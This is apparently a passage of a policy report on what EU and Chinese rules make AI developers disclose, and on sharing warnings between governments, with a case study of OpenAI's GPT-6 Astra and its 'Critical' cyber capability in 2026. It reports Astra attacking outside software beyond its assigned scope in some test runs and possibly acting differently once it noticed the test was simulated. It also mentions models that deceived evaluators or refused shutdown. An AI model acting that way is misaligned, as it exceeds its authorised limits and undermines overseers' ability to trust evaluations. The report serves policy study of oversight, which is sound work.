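This is a far better basis for a warning than the American transparency reports. Confidence, which the state laws mostly leave out, is among the best-covered items. The company also has to address all four risks.

The one exception is that a company may redact the report where national security law requires it. American officials assess the nuclear risk from Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting, so the AI Office might receive much less information about that risk than about the others.

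### When the report arrives and when it changes

If the company in the March example launched its model in Europe on 10 May as planned, the AI Office would have the report by that day. California's transparency report, which is less detailed, would be due the same day.

The company may also send the report up to 15 business days after the launch if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. In that case, it must send an interim report without delay, covering its reasons for going ahead and any wider changes in the risks from AI. The code of practice (Samwald and colleagues) doesn't require the interim report to include the test results. The AI Office might therefore not see the break-in result until the end of May, about 80 days after the finding and three weeks after customers started using the model.

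The company must update the report when it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. Examples include a near miss, a serious incident with a similar model, and new tools or further training that change what the model can do. It must also send an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model hasn't changed.

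Suppose instead that the March model had been on sale since January, and that testers got it to break into the network by attaching better tools. If the company planned to offer customers those tools, it would have to finish the update before offering them. If it had merely discovered what customers could already do, it would have "a reasonable amount of time" to complete the update, and then five business days to give the AI Office access. The code does not specify how long a "reasonable" time is, but a company could probably defend several weeks, because the update requires a full new risk assessment.

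### Incident reports

The code sets specific deadlines for incident reports, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or theft of weights | 5 days |
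| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

A company has twice as long to report a death as a break-in, perhaps because a break-in can spread to other networks within days.

The initial report covers the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence that it was involved, and what the company has done in response. The company must also pass on any recommendations for the authorities. These could go almost unchanged into a warning between states, since officials abroad would want to know what to do. Later reports add the root cause and any safeguards that failed. The company sends these reports at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. If it doesn't know something yet, it notes what is missing and sends the rest,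 much as a state does under the nuclear convention.

The legal basis for the code's line on stolen weights is uncertain. Article 3(49) of the Act doesn't mention weights or cybersecurity breaches, and where the code and the Act define a term differently, the Act's definition prevails. If a spy agency copied a model's weights and did nothing with them, the company might argue that no serious incident had happened. The Commission could answer that the theft of weights worth billions is itself serious harm to property. Latham & Watkins listed the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the code leaves unanswered. Most companies would presumably report a theft this large rather than rely on the argument that it wasn't a serious incident.

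### Companies that have not signed

The code binds only the companies that sign it. The list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI. xAI signed the chapter on safety and security, which is the one relevant to warnings, but rejected those on transparency and copyright. Euronews (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign, claiming that the code restricts innovation. Well-known Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are also missing from the list.

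Signing the code has advantages. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects regulators to assume that companies following the code comply with the Act. Samwald and colleagues wrote more cautiously that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

Companies that do not sign the code must still obey the Act if they sell such models in Europe. They have to explain how they comply by other means, and the Commission decides whether those means are adequate. They might send something like a model report, but they have not promised to define tiers, supply samples or report a cyberattack within five days. The Commission could therefore know far less about a crossing at Meta or DeepSeek than about the same crossing at OpenAI.

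### Models that stay inside the company

Companies must submit the model report for models they place on the EU market, but it is disputed how far this requirement covers a model that only the company itself uses.

The Act's preamble exempts a company's own model used purely internally, if the use isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. But models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", according to the text that Mishcon de Reya reproduces. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also excluded them from the exemption. The Commission's FAQ also counts internal use as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others. A company that used an unreleased model to write most of the code for a chatbot it sells in Europe might meet that test.

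However, the Act excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* concludes that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. The Commission's 2024 document is also less helpful than it first appears, because the exemption it discusses concerns models that a company has built into an AI system available to others or put into service. Losing that exemption doesn't obviously make the Act cover a model that has never been part of such a system.

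If the 140 employees in the March example used the model only for research in California, the narrower reading seems more likely to prevail. The company might then not have to send the EU a model report, however dangerous the test result. The duty to give notice about training compute might not apply either, because the FAQ describes it as covering models that a company intends to place on the EU market. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

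European officials have already had trouble learning about a model with a restricted release. In spring 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which had strong hacking abilities, only to selected technology and cybersecurity companies. The Commission held four or five meetings with Anthropic but still had no access in May, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model, and OpenAI had voluntarily offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission could not enforce the rules until August.

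### A report that always concludes the risk is acceptable

Under the code, a company may release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and it explains that judgement in a model report due at launch. If a company shelves a model because it considers the model too dangerous to sell, the report never comes due. Other governments might badly want to know about such a model, because someone could still steal the weights and a rival might be a few months from building something similar.

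Even when there is a report, the company does not have to put the tier crossing at the top. An official looking for the March finding would have to go through the test results for four kinds of risk, find the successful break-ins and compare them with the tiers in another document. An AI Office specialist could do this and write a good warning, but the company does not have to send a short message on 12 March telling the specialist to read the report.

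### The scientific panel's qualified alert

The alerts provided for in the Act come from outside experts. The European Commission has recruited 60 of them to a scientific panel that advises the AI Office. The panel may send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or meets the conditions for systemic risk and so belongs under the stricter rules.

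Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, an alert needs a contact point at the company, the facts and the panel's reasons, and any other information the panel considers relevant. It doesn't have to include any of the four core items on the warning form. This matters less because the alert is meant for an office that can demand the missing details from the company. A foreign government couldn't do that, so it would need a fuller message.

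Issuing an alert requires a simple majority of the panel's members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*. With all 60 seats filled, 31 experts would have to agree. They can send their evidence through a secure interface, but getting that many people to study a technical finding and vote on it could take longer than an urgent case allows.

The panel's bigger problem is finding out about incidents. In the March example, the company does not have to tell the panel about the break-in, though the panel might hear of it from a published paper, a worried employee or the AI Office. An alert is more likely to help with a model already on sale, because panel members can try it themselves.

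Before using its powers after an alert, the Commission must inform the AI Board, which is made up of representatives of the member states. An alert could therefore lead to a limited kind of warning between states inside the EU. It is unclear whether the panel has ever issued an alert. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has said that the Commission draws on the panel's recommendations, according to the news site Arab48.

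### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and other information from developers, and to run its own tests if the answers are insufficient. In extreme cases it can restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, according to etailment's *KI-Anbieter erhalten erste AI-Act-Anfragen* (2026). The Commission is building secure test environments to avoid relying on the companies' own results. It has also opened a tool for whistleblowers, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. A tester worried about the March finding could use this tool.

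The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of €20 billion could owe €600 million, far more than California's maximum for a single violation.

Within a month, the Commission had used its power to request information. In late August it sent some questions about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on sale, and others about copyright and training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) gave a total of more than 30 companies, but Mondaq gave that figure for the copyright questions alone, so it is uncertain how many companies had to answer questions about safety.

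The requests followed a summer in which AI agents being tested broke into other organisations' computers. In October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients and that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026). Receiving a request doesn't mean that a company has broken the law. Arab48 reported that on 11 October the Commission was still reviewing the replies.

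These powers could fill most of the gaps that a model report leaves for someone drafting a warning. The Commission could ask how many attempts the testers made, how many people have access and which software the model attacked. It could set a deadline and fine a company for a misleading answer. But it has to know enough to ask, and the August questions came after the intrusions.

### What the Commission may tell other governments

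Unlike the American state laws and the federal bills, the AI Act has an explicit rule on sharing confidential information with foreign authorities. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78* states that the Commission and the member states may exchange such information, where necessary, with "regulatory authorities of third countries". The two sides must first have a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection, and the exchange must comply with international and trade agreements.

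Model reports and incident reports fall under these rules. To send Beijing the details of the March model's safeguards, the Commission would need both an arrangement with China and a Chinese regulator to receive them. A foreign ministry or a military duty office might not count as a regulator. The Commission could have a similar difficulty with Washington, because CAISI isn't a regulator. Negotiating an arrangement during an emergency would take too long, so both sides would have to agree on one beforehand.

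A second provision may allow more. Under it, the confidentiality duties don't affect the authorities' rights and obligations on "the dissemination of warnings, including in the context of cross-border cooperation". Read broadly, this means the Commission could tell any government that a certain kind of model can break into a certain kind of network, as long as it kept the company's secrets out of the message. Read narrowly, the provision only preserves powers to warn that exist elsewhere in EU law, and "cross-border" refers to borders between member states. The broad reading would suit a short first message, but a full warning form, with the failure rate of a filter and the location of the weights, would be safer under a confidentiality arrangement.

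The Act also protects public and national security interests, according to the European Commission's *Recital 167*. Officials could therefore withhold details that would help an attacker, even where an arrangement exists. Under the rule on foreign regulators, the Commission "may" share information but does not have to, so a government whose hospitals were exposed could ask for a warning but not insist on one.

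## What China's rules collect

China's main binding rules on AI and cybersecurity require companies to register AI services that could influence public opinion, and network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents. They don't require a company to report that a model has reached a dangerous capability. The Chinese documents on hacking ability, biological weapons and loss of control are mostly voluntary. Beijing could therefore warn Washington about a cyberattack in some detail, but might know nothing about a capability that nobody has used yet.

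### Registering a public service

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to companies that offer the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio or video. If the service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", the company must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm. A popular chatbot presumably needs an assessment, while a tool that writes repair manuals might not. An earlier draft would have made every provider apply for an assessment before launch, according to the Library of Congress (2023).

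Article 2 exempts companies and research institutes that develop and use generative AI without offering it to the public. If the company in the March example were Chinese, its 140 employees could use the model indefinitely without the company having to register it. The company would have to deal with the regulator only because it planned to launch the model on 10 May.

The rules are less clear about companies that publish a model's weights, as many Chinese developers do. The measures define a provider as someone who uses the technology to provide a service, through a programmable interface or "other means". A company could argue that offering a file for download isn't a service. But the large developers also run chatbots, so they would usually have to register something.

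After launch, a provider that discovers customers using its service for illegal activities must act and report this to the authorities under Article 14. A Chinese company that caught a gang using its model to attack hospitals would have to report the gang, even if people directed every step and the attack failed. California's law probably wouldn't require this. But Article 14 sets no deadline and doesn't specify what the report must contain. It also applies only once a customer uses the service illegally, so the company needn't report a model's ability to attack hospitals before anyone tries.

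Officials can also inspect a service, and the provider must then explain its training data and algorithms and give any necessary technical help. An inspector who asked about hacking tests could probably get an answer, but would first need a reason to ask, as with the EU's powers to demand information.

### What the safety tests cover

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260), describes the assessment that companies submit when they register. The document lists 31 risks, most of them about content.

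| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, promoting terrorism, spreading false information |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, sex, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, revealing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, breaches of privacy |
| Poor answers in sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or unhelpful medical information |

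The company asks the model at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of all these risks. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of 300 questions that it shouldn't answer. It may refuse no more than 5% of another 300 that it should answer, including some on China's political system and history, so that companies can't pass with a chatbot that refuses everything.

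These tests measure how a service responds to its users. A request for malware might come under the item on endangering national security, but a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have written the malware. The March model could break into a well-defended network and still pass the Chinese assessment if its filter blocked enough of the questions.

In the same document, TC260 told companies to be cautious about AI that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on risks such as the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. But this passage is in chapter 4, and the assessment covers only chapters 5 to 8, so a company can complete every required entry in its report without mentioning any of these abilities.

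*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard on the same subject from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect on 1 November 2025. The Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI found in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, that the country's first national standards on AI security covered current harms but not emerging frontier risks.

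The regulator's priorities may also affect what companies discover. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference in July, describes Chinese frontier laboratories as generally treating safety as compliance, and officials as still focused on information security and content. A laboratory that tests only what the regulator asks about may never learn that its model can break into a network. A new reporting duty would therefore achieve little without a duty to test.

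### Reporting cybersecurity incidents

The national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents are much stricter. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued them in September 2025, and they took effect on 1 November, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025). They apply to everyone who operates a network in China, including AI companies.

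Latham & Watkins' *China’s CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* lists four levels of severity: general, relatively major, major and particularly major. Operators must report incidents at the second level or above. A leak of more than a million people's personal information reaches the second level. Mondaq's *China's new cyber incident reporting rules* gives much higher thresholds, apparently for the top level, such as a leak affecting 100 million people or disruption to transport and utilities for more than 10 million.

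The deadlines below come from an unofficial translation, China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*.

| Who has to report | To whom | Within |
|---|---|---|
| Operators of critical information infrastructure | The cybersecurity agency and the police | 1 hour |
| Bodies under central government agencies | Their own cyberspace affairs office | 2 hours |
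| Other network operators | The provincial cyberspace agency | 4 hours |

Latham & Watkins think the reporting period probably starts when the operator becomes aware of the incident. A provincial agency then has an hour to inform the CAC, which could therefore know of a serious incident at an AI company within five hours. The shortest deadline in the EU's code is two days.

The report has to include:

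- the systems involved, and when and where the incident began;
- its nature, scale and impact;
- the actions taken so far, and how well they worked;
- how the incident is likely to develop, and what further harm it could do;
- a first analysis of the causes;
- possible attackers, their methods and the flaws they exploited;
- the next steps, and any help the operator needs.

The nuclear convention has equivalents for the actions taken and the likely development, but California's incident form does not. If the operator can't work out the causes, impact or likely development in time, it may first send the basic facts and the actions taken, then send the rest within 24 hours. It must report important new information immediately and send a full analysis within 30 days of resolving the incident.

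Even so, the March finding falls outside these measures. They define an incident as an event that harms networks, information systems or data and adversely affects the country, society or economy, whereas a break-in on a simulated network harms nobody.

The measures also seem to require the operator of the damaged network to report, rather than the developer of the AI system that caused the damage. Suppose an American company's agent wiped the records of a Chinese bank. The bank would have to report this within hours and name possible attackers, and Beijing could then ask Washington about the agent. If a Chinese company's agent did the same to an American bank, the Chinese company's network would be unharmed, and China's reporting rules wouldn't apply to the American bank. Beijing might therefore learn of the attack from the Americans.

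Theft of a model's weights fits the rules more easily, because it is a theft of data from the developer's own network. Mondaq's list includes theft of "important data" that seriously threatens national security, as well as direct economic losses. A developer would probably have to report the theft of a leading model under one of these headings, even if nobody had been hurt. But "important data" is a legal category, and it is unclear whether regulators would include model weights in it.

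The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, doesn't fill the gap in reporting on capabilities. Its new passage on AI is in the chapter on supporting and promoting cybersecurity. AI Safety in China describes the passage mainly as a policy signal that creates no new binding duties for AI developers and doesn't directly address the use of AI for cyberattacks.

### Voluntary texts on dangerous capabilities

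TC260 has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The second version, from 2025, covers loss of control and the misuse of AI for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and includes a risk-grading scheme that regulators are supposed to adapt to their own industries. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says the framework isn't binding but could preview technical standards and possibly regulations.

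The third version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework came out on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). China and the United States announced their channel less than two weeks later. The framework has five risk levels and discusses models that deceived their evaluators or refused to shut down, according to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*. It would give each AI agent its own identity and require a person to approve high-risk actions. A reliable identity would help officials trace an agent after an intrusion abroad.

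The five levels could help Chinese officials compare reports from different companies, but officials would still have to define the levels in a warning to Washington. The two governments may also disagree about which risks belong on the list. According to OhmyNews, the framework treats supply disruption from other countries' export controls as a safety risk inherent in AI.

Under the new framework, companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results, and regulators would carry out spot checks. This would make the confidence level stated in a warning more reliable. But CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reports that Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said China still needed regular professional testing to check safety guardrails and find poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components.

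A TC260 working group discussed 16 proposed national standards on AI safety in May 2026, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes plans for eight standards on agents, including one on security testing. Voluntary standards can gain practical force if regulators expect companies to follow them when they register. In October, AI Safety in China also covered non-binding drafts of a general AI law written by experts.

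Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute, and Concordia AI have written a framework closer to those of American developers. It calls for empirical tests of extreme-risk capabilities before release, according to GCSP's opinion article *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026). A developer that followed the framework would produce the kind of finding that a warning between states needs. But the two organisations can't compel companies to run the tests or to pass the results to the CAC.

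Organizations outside the companies already test some Chinese models. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-backed research body, published tests of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated two as high risk and nine as medium risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Companies choose whether to take part in the academy's evaluations. Most of the reported results are anonymous, so someone in the Chinese system may know which model is dangerous while a foreign reader doesn't. Concordia also runs a public monitoring platform, which reported in August 2026 that several models had crossed a key threshold.

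Companies may also be telling officials more than the published rules require. In an interview cited by ChinAI, Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, said China's regulation of frontier AI doesn't require regular red-teaming and relies mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and "timely reporting to the government". Informal reports could be fast and detailed, but the public texts don't show how often companies make them, what they contain or what happens if a company doesn't report.

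### A Chinese model with strong hacking abilities

In August 2026 Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3 and claimed that the model had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that the company also published a record of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. Zhipu delayed publishing the model's weights and restricted its most sensitive functions to vetted security partners. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights.

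A foreign government could learn from these announcements that the model was good at finding flaws, and also which software was exposed and who had access. But the company chose to publish this information. If it had kept GLM-5.3 for its own staff, neither the registration rules nor the incident measures would have made it report the model's abilities. It is unclear whether the company told the CAC before its announcement.

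### What Chinese officials could put on the warning form

| Core item | Before any harm | After a serious cyber incident | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability crossed | Not required | Attack methods and the flaws exploited | Missing for capabilities, partly covered for incidents |
| Confidence | Evidence for the results of content tests | First analysis of the causes, then a full one | Missing for capabilities, partly covered for incidents |
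| Affected domains | Mostly content, discrimination and data | Systems involved, scale and impact | Missing for biological risk and loss of control, well covered for damaged networks |
| Mitigation status | Safeguards on a public service | Actions taken, how well they worked, next steps and likely development | Partly covered before harm, well covered afterwards |

Officials may have trouble sharing even the information they hold. The measures on generative AI require people who take part in assessments and inspections to protect state and commercial secrets and not to "unlawfully provide" them to others. That wording leaves room for lawful sharing, but neither those measures nor the incident measures provide for warnings to foreign governments. Some Chinese institutions want such warnings. According to AI Safety in China, a report from the World Internet Conference, which has close ties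 to the CAC, proposed cross-border early warning with shared testing tools.

The incident report covers mitigation well, but it may not include what the AI's developer has done. If an AI agent damages a hospital's network, the hospital can report that it has disconnected its servers and restored its backups, but it probably doesn't know whether the developer has shut down the agent or whether other copies are still running.

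## A capability crossed without reported harm: GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

A case close to the invented March example occurred in August 2026. OpenAI's tests suggested that an unreleased model, Astra, might be able to break into well-defended systems without human help, and nobody had reported any harm from it. Because OpenAI itself announced the finding, the warning form can be filled in for particular dates and compared with what the law required the company to tell officials.

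### From "cannot rule out" to a firm finding

OpenAI calls its safety framework the Preparedness Framework, and Critical is its top level for cyber ability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, gives the definition. A model is at the Critical level if it can do either of two things:

- find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened (specially protected) real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks, with no human intervention;
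- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI had concluded the night before that it could not rule this out for Astra. It cited a few days of internal tests and the views of experts, but published no results. Its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High, the next level down. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and promised to have "relevant government agencies" and some safety organisations test the model. Its framework required it to slow development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

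The finding was still tentative on 18 August, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that Astra "may have" the capability and that many training and testing jobs remained on hold. Astra was one reason for that summer's pauses, and the July break-in at Hugging Face, which involved other models, was another.

OpenAI published its firm finding on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of writing attacks for known software flaws. OpenAI worried that some of those flaws had appeared in Astra's training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unreported flaws. In separate trials supervised by experts, Astra took control of a computer through a hardened browser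 and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later. OpenAI first gave access to a limited set of organisations and kept the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published the same day, describes the tests in much more detail. Astra took 29 hours to complete the attack on a version of the browser without some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to make it work on the official version. The experts supervised for safety and gave the model no ideas.

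The card also includes results from Irregular, an outside security company that tested how well the models could find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target.

### What the British tests added

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra before its release and published its own account on 28 September. AISI tested whether the model would stay within its assignment. Astra worked on difficult simulated cyber tests in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by mistake. Other language models simulated everything Astra could reach, so it couldn't damage real systems. The testers also switched off the filters that normally block such activity.

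In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an attack on outside software that other programs depend on, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra still did this occasionally when the instructions limited the exercise to listed local systems. AISI considered it possible that the model would attempt the same thing outside a simulation, but said the main limitation was that Astra may have noticed signs that the environment wasn't real and behaved differently as a result.

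The system card gives a lower figure, 12% (60 of 499 runs), from the institute's earlier tests. That fell to 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. It is unclear why the 12% and 29.2% differ. A government passing on either figure would need to include how the test was set up.

The 29.2% result is also not what a reader would expect from OpenAI's post of 1 September. In a company test with planted targets outside the assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the targets in 56% of runs and Astra in none. The set-ups differ, so both results can be correct. But a government relying only on the company's test would have told other governments that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its limits, and would have had to send a correction a few weeks later.

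### The warning form on two dates

The table shows the warning form filled in with only what OpenAI had made public by each date. It leaves out the system card and AISI's results, which came later.

| Item | 7 August | 1 September |
|---|---|---|
| Capability crossed | Astra may be able to attack many hardened systems through unknown flaws, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, without human help. Finding of 6 August. Blank: any task it completed or failed. | Astra took control of a computer through a hardened browser, and of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account. Blank: the hardest related task it failed. |
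| Confidence | Not ruled out, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessment. Blank: attempts, successes, time, tools, outside checks. | Shown, in the company's own tests. Blank: attempts and time for the browser and operating system, outside checks. |
| Affected domains | Cyber: possibly over the threshold. Blank: biological risk, loss of control, exposed software and countries. | Cyber: over the threshold. Loss of control: two reassuring company tests, no threshold given. Blank: biological risk, most of the exposed products, countries. |
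| Mitigation status | Unreleased. Some internal work paused; stricter isolation, monitoring and protection of the weights under way. Blank: number of people with access, any theft, release date, next review. | Release "soon", with advanced cyber functions limited at first. The model refused 91.5% of requests designed to get round its safeguards. Blank: number of people with access, any theft, exact release date, next review. |
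| Sender, time and update number | A company's public post. Blank: a government office, a contact, the time of the next update. | A company's public post, with more detail promised at launch. Blank: a government office, a contact. |

The capability entry for 7 August only repeats the threshold. A foreign official would have known what to worry about but had nothing to give specialists who wanted to build a similar test. By 1 September that entry was usable. The confidence entry was still weak, because OpenAI's description would fit one success in one attempt as well as one in fifty.

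The system card supplied several of the missing details two days later. It gave the hours, the tools and Irregular's results, but not the number of attempts on the browser and the operating system. It rated Astra High for biological and chemical risk and below High for speeding up AI research. It also listed the disasters OpenAI had planned its safeguards around: a self-spreading attack on a widely used system, disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance costing billions of dollars. These suggest which industries a warning should reach. OpenAI withheld the names of the browser and the operating system because some users might not have installed the fixes yet. That seems right for a public document, but a confidential message between governments could have included the names.

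### What the law required on those dates

California's law and the EU's AI Act applied in August 2026, but the New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force. The table assumes that OpenAI is a large frontier developer under California's definition, which it almost certainly is.

| Regime | Due on 7 August or 1 September because of the finding | Due at the release on 3 September |
|---|---|---|
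| California | No incident report. Perhaps an update to the confidential summary of risks from internal use | A public transparency report |
| US federal government | Nothing | Nothing |
| European Union | Nothing automatic | A confidential model report, if Astra went on the European market that day |
| China | Nothing | Nothing, unless OpenAI offered the model to the public in mainland China |

Astra had not hurt anyone, and no one had reported a theft of its weights, so the finding was not a critical safety incident under California law. It more plausibly belonged in the quarterly summary of risks from internal use. OpenAI could hardly have left it out and called its internal use safe, because it had paused internal work on Astra over the danger and had said publicly that the model might cause harm during development even without a malicious user. But if OpenAI's summaries follow calendar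 quarters, the next was due on 30 September, 54 days after the first announcement and nearly four weeks after the release.

California's law probably affected how OpenAI responded to the finding. Fortune (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as an internal policy, but California requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If the Preparedness Framework is part of OpenAI's published framework, the company could have been fined for continuing without the safeguards it had promised. It may therefore have been legally required to slow down without being required to tell the state why.

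The US government had no legal right to the finding. If OpenAI had offered the full 30 days' access that the June executive order encourages, government testers would have had the model from 4 August, before the company reached its own conclusion. There is no public confirmation that they had it then. A personal blog post, *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), says the US government was among Astra's first testers, which is plausible because OpenAI has a voluntary testing agreement with CAISI.

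The European Commission had gained the power to demand information only five days before the first announcement, and OpenAI's post gave the Commission a reason to use it. OpenAI received questions later that month, but it is not known whether they covered Astra. The company has signed the code of practice, so it had to give the AI Office a model report when it put Astra on the European market. If that happened on 3 September and the office allowed the extra 15 business days, the full report could have arrived as late as 24 September.

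As far as the public record shows, OpenAI volunteered both the August post and the September designation. The system card was partly voluntary. California required a summary of the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It did not require the figure of 86 out of 226, the 29 hours or the institute's unflattering results, so a much less detailed card would probably have been legal.

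Outsiders cannot establish what governments learned in private. California keeps the internal-use summaries confidential, the AI Office does the same with notices and model reports, and the American tests are classified. The system card's section on safeguards summarises a fuller internal report, which OpenAI may or may not have shown to officials. A government might therefore have been able to fill in most of the form in early August, but it is equally possible that every government except Britain's had little more than the blog post.

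### The 25 days between the findings

OpenAI made its first announcement 27 days before the release and its firm finding two days before. A reporting duty triggered only by a firm finding would have left another government just two days to prepare, even if the company and officials had passed the report on immediately. With a seven-day deadline, as in Representative Moran's bill, the report could have arrived on 8 September, when customers were already using the model. The bill's "reasonably believes" wording might not have covered the August finding.

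Such a duty would also give companies a reason to delay the conclusion. Testing a model for another month is often sensible, and outsiders would find it hard to tell a careful company from one avoiding a report.

Some findings never become certain. OpenAI treats Astra as High for biological risk as a precaution, because the model scored above provisional thresholds on three of four tests when OpenAI counted refusals as successes. The company thinks two of those tests may have become too easy to be informative, and says laboratory studies could still change its conclusion. A rule that required developers to report only findings they were certain of would leave this one out, although a foreign health ministry might want to know about it.

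The argument for waiting is that the August message would have been mostly blank. If governments received several such messages a year and most came to nothing, they might stop reading them carefully. Astra is a single case, so it doesn't show how often a company that can't rule out a capability later confirms it. The model was also still inside OpenAI, so the immediate dangers to other countries were theft and an accident in testing. But even an incomplete message on 7 August would have let a foreign government ask which systems Astra had attacked and when the release was planned, and its agencies could have used the four weeks to find their most exposed systems.

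### Translating "Critical"

"Critical" is defined only in OpenAI's framework. The definition is public, but an official would still have to interpret "many", "hardened" and "critical systems". OpenAI reported success against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, while Irregular reported no success against fully hardened targets. These statements are consistent if the two companies mean different things by "hardened". Someone who read only one of them could easily think Astra is much more or much less dangerous than the full evidence suggests.

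*Path to Astra* also doesn't specify which of the two abilities put the model at Critical. The evidence and the company's plain-language summary fit the first ability, finding and exploiting unknown flaws. A government worried about that ability would ask software makers to prepare fixes quickly, while one worried about complete attacks on an organisation's network would put more effort into monitoring and into isolating important systems.

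On 4 September one foreign agency, Thailand's computer emergency response team (ThaiCERT), told Thai organisations in *Preparing for Impact* (2026) that Astra was at Critical, the highest level in OpenAI's framework. It explained the level in much the same words as OpenAI's summary. The notice was quick and probably useful, but it depended on OpenAI publishing the finding first, and it used OpenAI's scale.

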